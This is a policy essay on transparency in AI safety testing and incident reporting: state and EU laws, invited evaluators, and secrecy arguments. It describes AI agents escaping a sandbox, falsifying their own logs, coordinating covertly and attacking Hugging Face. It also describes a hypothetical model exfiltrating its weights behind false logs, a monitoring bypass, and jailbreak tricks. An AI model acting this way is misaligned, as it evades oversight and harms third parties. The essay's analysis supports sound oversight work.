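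A right to test would remove the risk that developers withdraw, which is the best excuse for gentle reporting. But officials would still choose which results to publish, so the right alone would not show outsiders more than they see now. Parliament could instead require UK AISI to publish a list of every test after the model's release, with either the result or a reason for withholding it. This would help even if testing stayed voluntary. Some developers might then refuse to take part, but the public could see that they were missing from the list.

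## What AI laws and invited evaluators make public

British law leaves publication to UK AISI's discretion, while the European Union and three American states require developers of frontier models to publish some safety information. Developers must also report serious incidents to a public authority, but these reports normally stay confidential.

### Three state laws

The earliest state law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) later copied much of its wording. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

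All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put most duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they look for dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

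Under these laws, customers get some safety information by launch day, whereas CAISI's report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after the model. But that information comes in a summary the developer writes. The laws prohibit the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The developer also decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike the NRC's rule on trade secrets, the state laws don't require an official to approve a redaction. In California, the attorney general can sue a developer whose published document doesn't meet the law's requirements, for up to $1 million per violation.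 In New York, the maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

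Under the safety chapter, a developer gives the AI Office its safety framework and a detailed report on each model. It publishes summaries of both only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The developer makes that judgement first, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

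Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the law to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, security interests and the authorities' own investigations, among other things. Officials can still warn the public about a dangerous model, but they don't have to publish incident reports.

European officials can therefore read more than California officials can, but the public may find more on developers' websites because of California's law.

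| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| What the public sees | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework and a report on each new model | The same as in California | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
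| Who redacts the public version | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What happens to the report | Confidential under Article 78 | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law |
| Yearly summary of incidents | None required | Anonymised, from January 2027 | Anonymised, from January 2028 | Anonymised, from January 2029 |

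In the three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Will anyone publish the audits?

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

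The auditor must state whether the company substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, describe any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls. The audit could show, for example, that a company skipped a risk assessment it had promised in its framework. The audit does not have to include new tests of the model, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

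Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the company can make them read on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The NRC has similar arrangements for reading calculations on company portals. The company redacts the audit report before sending it to the state, and even if officials ask to see the report, the law gives them access "with redactions". The law also exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from disclosure, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. However, it gives officials no clear right to demand them.

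An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits in California from 2030. According to *SB 53*, a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Outsiders could read about these concessions before the final vote.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to assess and certify AI models. Each organisation would have reported aggregated results to the Legislature and the attorney general every year. Legislators could have learned how often models failed, but not which models failed.

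### One incident, ten months

In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers on March 1, 2027, that one of its models has copied itself to an outside server. The model is already on sale in Europe and California, and the developer's engineers also use it internally. Nobody is hurt, but the model hid the transfer by feeding false logs to the software that monitors it.

California's law covers the theft or leak of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) only if someone dies or is injured. The developer still has to report this incident because the model deceived the developer to get around monitoring, outside any test of that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the European code, a model copying out its own weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

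| Date | What happens | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Staff discover the copy | Nothing |
| By March 6 | The developer sends a first report to the AI Office | Nothing, unless officials issue a warning |
| By March 16 | The developer reports to California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| By April 3 | An update goes to the AI Office, with another every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident | Nothing |
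| By June 30 | The final European report is due, 60 days after the developer resolves the incident on May 1 | Nothing |
| September | The developer releases its next model, with a public report | Perhaps a mention of new safeguards |
| By January 1, 2028 | California's yearly summary is due | That an unnamed developer had an incident of this kind |

The developer could announce the incident at any point, and a journalist might find out about it. If neither happened, outsiders would wait ten months for a summary that mentioned the incident without naming the developer. A customer who had used the model all that time could not tell from the summary whether it was the one that had escaped. Because there are so few large developers, even a vague description might reveal which one was involved, which gives officials a reason to make the summary vaguer.

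California's summary goes to the Legislature and the governor. The public should be able to read it too, because its entry in the state's register of such reports, the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a link to each edition. The first edition is due on January 1, 2027.

SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger or a violation. That protection does not cover staff who tell a newspaper. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but officials have to review only developers' reports.

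### Three researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal hacking tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been working separately coordinated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

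It is unclear whether California's law required OpenAI to report this. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Some agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions, which looks like deception to subvert monitoring. But in the cases that outside researchers later examined, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents had shown a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. The public cannot use the state's records law to find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt.

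OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, eight days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. It later invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what the models had done. METR is the non-profit that UK AISI also asked to review its own failed test, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail the terms of an investigation into AI agents' misbehaviour during a hacking test. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist carried it out. On July 29, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such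 incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could cover, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the data they saw came from July 7 or later.

The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. They read or analysed about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

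The investigators had good reason to check whether OpenAI had given them a selective sample. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they got a much larger set. They picked 100 messages at random from the main message board and tried to trace each to an agent in their records. From this, they estimated that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check covered only that board, but it gives readers better reason to trust the evidence than the company's word would have.

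Some records ran to millions of words, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. These reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no deliberate lying by the AI reviewers but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

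### OpenAI's right to redact

Wijk and colleagues published their report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but could redact any other non-public information. It removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model, among other things. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

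The investigators had one safeguard, a statement at the top of the report that indicates whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe. According to the statement, OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the report. If OpenAI had cut a damaging finding and refused to let the investigators mention the cut, they could have changed the statement so that readers would know to be suspicious, even without learning what the finding was.

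This safeguard covers only what the investigators saw. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. The investigation's scope excluded all of this, as well as the causes of the behaviour in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and whether its planned fixes would work.

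METR had wanted fuller investigations to cover several of these subjects, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also accepted that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. That is a fair defence of the three researchers' six days of work, but the excluded subjects were the most likely to reveal carelessness at OpenAI rather than misbehaviour by its models.

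The report was still more revealing than anything the state laws would have required. It quotes the agents' reasoning at length, whereas OpenAI's own report contains almost no verbatim model reasoning, an omission that the LessWrong essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. The investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so their involvement is not an endorsement of it.

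In a LessWrong discussion of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter argued that nobody should call it independent. OpenAI could redact the text, the commenter said, and if it disliked the result, it could refuse access next time or stop providing free computing, which in this case was worth roughly $400,000. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice when their first data proved inadequate.

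Both points are right, and together they show how much the report depended on the company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they substantially expanded and revised the report after each return visit. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, the public would have read a much weaker account. The critic goes too far in dismissing the report, since the researchers disclosed their terms and tested whether the data were complete. But one cooperative case can't show whether invited evaluators would publish a finding that a company badly wanted to suppress, or whether the company would let them back afterwards.

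### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding third-party evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators who work inside a company all year could notice problems much earlier than those who arrive after an attack, and at OpenAI they might have seen the message boards in May.

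Whether outsiders would benefit depends on the terms. An embedded evaluator who finds such a message board needs the right to report it to the public, or at least to a regulator, without the company's permission. Otherwise the company could keep the discovery private, just as it could if its own staff had made it. In a long placement, an evaluator could also come to share the company's view of which problems matter, as the NRC's inspector general warned could happen to regulators. It would help if a company had to explain publicly why it had removed an evaluator, because otherwise it could easily punish criticism by quietly dismissing the critic.

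### What outsiders learn about the regulator

All these arrangements reveal more about developers than about the officials who oversee them. Suppose a developer in New York reports an incident after ten days, when the limit is 72 hours. Its manager phones an official, who quietly agrees to overlook the delay, much as in the case of the cracked pump. The state's yearly summary has to describe incidents without naming companies, and nothing requires it to mention late reports or the official's response.

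An outsider might still find some evidence of the phone call. New York exempts incident reports and companies' risk assessments from its records law, but not every email or memo the office writes about them. A records request could produce a note of the call, if the official made one and no other exemption applied. As with FOIA, though, the requester would first need a reason to ask.

Under California's and New York's AI laws, the attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty, so enforcement would normally leave a public file. But the attorney general doesn't have to publish a reason for deciding not to sue, and neither law lets a private citizen sue instead.

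Illinois's audits may expose some of this indirectly. If a published audit reports that a developer materially violated the law and the attorney general does nothing, outsiders can see the violation and ask why no lawsuit followed. The developer redacts the audit, but none of the permitted grounds for redaction obviously covers a bare finding that it failed to comply.

EU residents can request Commission documents, including the AI Office's. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless a stronger public interest favours release. Both exceptions could easily apply to an incident file. Someone who suspects the AI Office mishandled a case can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who can inspect the Commission's files and publish a conclusion without publishing the evidence.

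## The security argument for keeping AI test findings secret

The White House has defended the secrecy of its AI testing on security grounds but has not explained its reasoning in detail. It argues that parts of the process need to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. It did not respond when Semafor asked why it was also keeping the unclassified framework private. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order published in the Federal Register, makes the benchmarking process classified and calls for nondisclosure terms when companies submit models, but gives no specific reason for either.

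Between them, researchers and commentators have made a fuller case with four premises: a detailed finding can help someone misuse a model, attackers can exploit a known weakness that hasn't been repaired, published test questions leak into training data, and rival states can learn from results what a government is able to measure. All four are at least partly true, but they justify withholding different things.

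### Findings that help attackers

Some test records are close to being instructions for an attack. The log of a successful simulated attack may include the prompts that got the model to attempt it, the tools it needed and the order of the steps. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Criminals could also use a detailed public benchmark for hacking as a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

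Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that officials should withhold anything that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, he argues that officials can do this with targeted restrictions, and sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria evaluators use. GAO took roughly this approach when it withheld the prompts and plans from its covert test of four chatbots. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly wanted to share general insights widely and reserve detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

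Deciding how much detail is too much is harder. An attacker who learns that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking challenges still doesn't know how to solve any of them. With a breakdown by type of attack, he would know which jobs to give the model, so testers might reasonably publish the overall score and withhold the breakdown.

### Weaknesses nobody has repaired

A one-sentence description of an AI model's weakness can be all an attacker needs to exploit it, whereas someone who reads about a cracked pump in a nuclear plant still has to get into the plant. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

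Weaknesses in a company's internal controls can be just as simple. In March 2026, an evaluator from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. Publishing that before Anthropic could respond would have been reckless.

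The American framework may leave developers little time to fix weaknesses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. If testers find a weakness at that stage, the developer may have to delay the launch or release the model without fixing it.

The case for secrecy weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw. The same trick may still work on another company's model, which can justify a longer delay before publishing, but not an indefinite one. If people have already downloaded a model, its developer can't force them to install the fix, so waiting until every copy is safe would mean never warning anyone.

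Secrecy can also slow repairs, because a developer has less reason to hurry if it expects a flaw never to become public. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders led companies to release software patches much faster.

### Test questions that leak into training

A model that saw the test questions during training can score well by remembering the answers. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The models may also have become too good for the test, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

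*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment on four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained further to become assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a standard test, then let it keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered the question, then wrote out other questions from the same test with the official answers, and even copied a typing error. Across the experiment, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science test.

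The researchers then marked the answer to every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85 to 69, moving it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those questions anyway. But two of the other models lost less than two points each, so a model can score well without leaked questions.

Hidden grading rules may leak too. One task asked for a Bach-style harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checked. An automated judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's answers on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor.

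Other research suggests that leaks rarely change which models rank highest. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared the rankings of 47 public models on original test questions and on paraphrased versions. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In *GIM* (2026), models' results on the public and private parts of one test correlated at about 0.97.

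This reassures a buyer who wants the best model, but safety tests often compare a model with a fixed threshold. If leaked questions add ten points to every score, the ranking stays the same, but several models could cross the threshold only because of the leak.

The effect of exposing test questions also depends on what the test measures. In a test of hacking ability, memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of safeguards, a developer that knows the questions can train its model to refuse those particular requests, which makes the model look safer than it is. Testers therefore have especially good reason to hide the questions they use to test safeguards.

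Evaluators need to hide their test questions from developers most of all. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record every question. *Position* (2025) calls this a problem of mutual privacy, because the developer wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to protect its test. It argues that current methods protect evaluators particularly poorly. The American government faces a similar problem with its classified threshold, which it can share with developers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

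Testers can hide questions without hiding much else. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests how well AI models know Australian clinical policy. Its designers published their method and 30 of the 142 questions, and they set the 90% threshold before running any model. They note that a real check for contamination would need something like a published hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the hidden questions. A government tester could publish the hash at the start and the questions once it retired the test, which would also let outsiders confirm that nobody had changed the questions.

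### What rival states could learn

When a government publishes test results, it also reveals what it can test. If its hardest published exercise is a 32-step attack, a rival may guess that it can't yet measure anything harder. Publishing results on an unreleased model would also reveal to the rival what American companies were about to have. A commentator at Semafor defends the framework partly on these grounds, arguing that early access could give the US government a strategic advantage in cyber offence and defence, "something you'd want to keep private anyway".

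Even friendly governments may have reason to limit what they share with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the two countries' institutes should tell their counterparts abroad, and puts detailed evaluation methods and the results of pre-deployment tests in a "gray area". But one risk it identifies in sharing results is damage to the institutes' relationship with developers, which is more a commercial problem than a military one.

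After launch, a rival can often access a model and run its own tests, so it learns little about the model from a published score. It might still learn about the tests, but it could learn just as much about them from a report on a Chinese model, such as UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3. The security argument for secrecy is much stronger for intelligence agencies' most sensitive tests than for the kind of work CAISI used to publish.

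### What the premises justify

| Concern | What it justifies withholding | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Prompts, attack logs and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | As long as they would help an attacker, perhaps indefinitely |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | How the weakness works, and sometimes which model has it | Until the repair or a fixed deadline |
| Leaks into training | Questions, answers and hidden grading rules | Until testers retire the test |
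| Rival states | The most sensitive tests, their limits and the exact threshold | Until officials replace them |

None of these concerns directly supports hiding the list of models tested. Once a model is on sale, its existence is public, and including it on the list doesn't reveal its test results.

The security argument doesn't justify keeping the basic procedure secret, such as who reviews a model, how long they have, who decides and how a developer can object. An attacker can do little with that information, but without it outsiders can't tell whether officials treated one company differently from another. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance" of benchmarks it can't see. Officials could answer part of that complaint by describing what the tests cover without publishing the questions.

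A notice can also disclose that testers raised a concern without saying what it was. If it said only that testers had found one serious problem with a model and that details would follow by a certain date, it would contain no exploit.

### Whether a bare result is dangerous

A defender of secrecy can reply that publishing a test result without the method still helps attackers choose a model. If a government reports that one company's safeguards failed, criminals know which product to try first, and they can look for a method themselves.

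How much a published finding helps attackers depends on how hard the weakness is to find. Suppose ten models are on the market and only one has weak safeguards. An attacker who tries them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average to reach the weak one. If a government names the weak model, he needs only one. That saves him about 45 minutes if each attempt takes ten minutes with a publicly known trick, but four and a half months if each takes a month of specialist work.

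The security argument for secrecy is weak if a model's safeguards fail against well-known tricks, because attackers will try those tricks on every model anyway. Customers would gain much more from a published warning than attackers would. If only an expert could find the weakness, the argument is a good reason to wait for a repair before publishing the safeguard result.

The security argument is weaker for results about what a model can do, because developers often announce those themselves. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of software vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An attacker might trust the AI Security Institute's hacking test results for that model more than Anthropic's publicity, but he could already learn from the publicity which model to look at.

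If officials publish good results immediately and delay only the bad ones, attackers will soon learn to read a delay as a sign of weakness, and withholding the result will no longer hide much. Officials can avoid this by publishing every model's safeguard results on the same timetable.

The same reasoning applies to notices that testers raised a concern. If testers raise one about almost every model, which is plausible since UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, a notice won't single anyone out. If concerns were rare, a notice would help attackers more, and officials would have a better case for holding it back for a few weeks, but still no reason to hide it permanently.

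### One test record, field by field

In a hypothetical case, a government institute tests a model called Heron 2 before its scheduled launch on March 1, 2027. The testers find that it is good at hacking and that they can get around its safeguards. The developer asks to launch on schedule anyway. In the table, "now" means launch day.

| Field | What the record contains | Who can read it | Reason |
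|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2 | Public now | Customers know that it exists |
| Date | Tests on February 3–14 | Public now | Readers can see how much time the testers had |
| Method | 40 private hacking challenges with safeguards off, then an expert attempt to defeat the safeguards | Outline public now; questions and prompting techniques for cleared readers only | Readers can judge the approach from the outline, but leaked questions would spoil the test |
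| Score | Solved 24 of 40 challenges | Public now | The total contains no instructions |
| Exploit details | A working attack on a widely used file-transfer program | Cleared readers only | Criminals could use it against anyone who hasn't updated the program |
| Weakness | Splitting a request across several chats defeats the safeguards within 20 minutes | Public after repair | An attacker needs only the description |
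| Developer's response | Asked to launch on schedule and promised a fix by April 15 | Public after repair | The full response describes the weakness and the planned fix |
| Government's decision | Raised one serious concern but did not oppose the launch | Public now | Outsiders need to know that there is a decision to question |

On launch day, the public would learn that the government had an unresolved concern and had not opposed the launch. If the developer finished its repair on April 15, the public would then learn what the weakness was and that the company had asked to launch without waiting. People could compare the official's reasons with the evidence and with her treatment of other companies.

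Under this compromise, customers would have been using a vulnerable model for six weeks before the public could read the developer's request. An outsider could ask about the decision on March 1 but wouldn't have the evidence to argue against it. The arrangement would therefore be better at deterring later favours than at stopping this one.

### Deadlines, logs and cleared readers

If findings became public only after repair, officials could hide a weakness forever when the developer never repaired it. Software researchers deal with this problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and they agree on when to publish. A deadline stops the maker from delaying publication indefinitely.

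For Heron 2, the deadline might be May 30, 90 days after launch. If the developer had not fixed the weakness by then, the institute could publish how severe it was and that the developer had missed its promised deadline, while withholding the exact trick. The institute would also have to report the flaw in the file-transfer program to that program's maker, which may be unrelated to the AI developer.

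The cybersecurity community has developed this practice over three decades, and the research on faster patches that *FLARE-AI* cites is evidence that it works. The practice fits AI less well. *FLARE-AI* notes that existing systems lack precedents for many flaws specific to machine learning, and that coordination is especially difficult when one flaw affects several AI systems. If a jailbreak works on six companies' models, the slowest company could delay publication for everyone, so the deadline should apply even if only five have fixed the flaw.

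METR's work at Anthropic succeeded without a formal process because the company cooperated. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public account describes no escalation procedure that would have applied if the company had refused to fix them.

Outsiders also need to know what officials are holding back. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for research that might be dangerous to publish. A committee with outside members would have to state who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction would be enough, how widely to share the material, and when to reconsider. The committee would publish a log entry, signed by its members, giving the type of material, the level of disclosure and the review date. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second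 committee, and at least half of that committee's members would be new.

For Heron 2, the entry might list one attack log, one set of test questions and one unrepaired weakness, with a review date for each. Like the NRC's audit summaries, it would not disclose the items' contents. The NRC's policy at Erwin did not meet this standard because the policy itself was secret.

Navaie's procedure is still a proposal, and current practice often falls far short of it. In a small pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that only one met the standard for transparency. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's broader report on AI risk leaves out some context without marking each omission. The blank pages that Marcus published about the American framework were even less useful.

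Developers may also resist keeping a full record if someone could use it against them in court. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling wanted liability protections for this reason. Such protections might cover a company that reports a weakness promptly, but should not cover one that conceals it.

A log is useful only if the agency keeps it honestly. As with the NRC's secret records, an inspector general or a legislative committee outside the agency should be able to check the entries and publish a conclusion. For AI tests, they would need full access, including to exploit details and earlier drafts of the findings. If Heron 2's weakness was rated "critical" in a draft and "moderate" in the final version, they could ask who changed the rating and why.

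This kind of access worked reasonably well for Congress at Erwin. It worked less well at Oconee, where the released records still don't settle the complaint an engineer took to the inspector general.

The June order requires no report to Congress on American AI testing, and in September TechRadar described Congress as "also in the dark" about the framework. The NSA's director also decides which models cross the threshold that his agency helps set. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards, on the grounds that nobody outside the process can catch errors.

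Those centres could supply expertise that congressional staff often lack, and they could work with classified tests. But they depend on government funding, and the Defense Department would choose the assessors for a process in which the NSA, part of the department, has a leading role. They would be more convincing as technical advisers to a committee or an inspector general, who could decide what to tell the public.

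## Commercial secrecy and voluntary cooperation

Companies have commercial reasons to want test results kept secret, and the best precedent for allowing this comes from the nuclear industry. For more than forty years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the owners of American reactors fund and run, has graded every commercial nuclear plant in the country without publishing the grades. Its defenders think the secrecy has made reactors safer.

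### A private inspector for nuclear plants

INPO grew out of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. According to Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, the presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that obeying government rules was not enough to make a plant safe, and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards. Plant owners set up INPO before the end of the year.

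Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at a site. The team watches operators at work and compares the plant with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the NRC's rules. The owner's chief executive then gets a private briefing and a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.

INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, so it relies heavily on embarrassment among peers. In a closed session at a yearly conference, it shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Michael Morris, who then ran the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that executives return a call from INPO's head immediately.

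Reactor owners also have financial reasons to cooperate. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's evaluations when setting premiums. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power and despises the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance cover of the plant where it happened, so each company has a direct stake in how the others run their reactors.

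The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed more than a hundred people about this system for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. According to Rees, secrecy makes INPO's criticism both better informed and harsher. A shift supervisor can show an INPO visitor a sloppy procedure without expecting to read about it in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The visitor can be blunt because only people who understand the plant will see the report.

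American reactors went from producing less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s, and unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to less than one. INPO's share of the credit is hard to work out, because the NRC also tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after the accident, and large companies later bought many plants from small local owners and ran them more efficiently. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave the companies most of the credit and listed INPO as one of several organisations that had helped.

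Researchers have no good comparison group for measuring INPO's effect, since every American plant has had both INPO and the NRC. INPO also keeps its plant grades secret. If it published them, outsiders could check whether plants improved faster after a bad grade, much as GAO compared the NRC's regions. INPO plausibly helped a great deal, and Rees's interviews are decent evidence of how, but they are weaker evidence that publishing more would have made it less effective.

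### Two rulings on confidential information

INPO also prepares reports on accidents and near misses so that other plants can learn from them. It gave these to the NRC on condition that the agency not pass them on without INPO's consent. In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group linked to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, requested them under FOIA. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information obtained from a person".

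At first, the appeals court required evidence that publication would do harm. In 1987, it told the NRC to show precisely how releasing the reports would make such reports harder to get in future, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions*. A trial judge then accepted the argument that disclosure would create "antagonism" and make the NRC less effective. The appeals court reversed that decision too, according to the 1991 edition.

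In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and sided with the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority kept the old test, which was based on harm, but only for information that companies must provide. Information that a company gives voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it. The NRC therefore won without having to prove that INPO would stop sharing its reports.

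The Critical Mass group had warned that an agency and an industry could abuse such a rule by agreeing to call a submission voluntary when the agency could have demanded it. The majority replied that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. That may be right about the statute, but it leaves an agency an obvious way to quietly accommodate the industry.

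The Supreme Court went further in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each store nationwide received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning, so the government need not show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy, though the Court did not decide whether that assurance is essential. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

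### A FOIA request for the Heron 2 file

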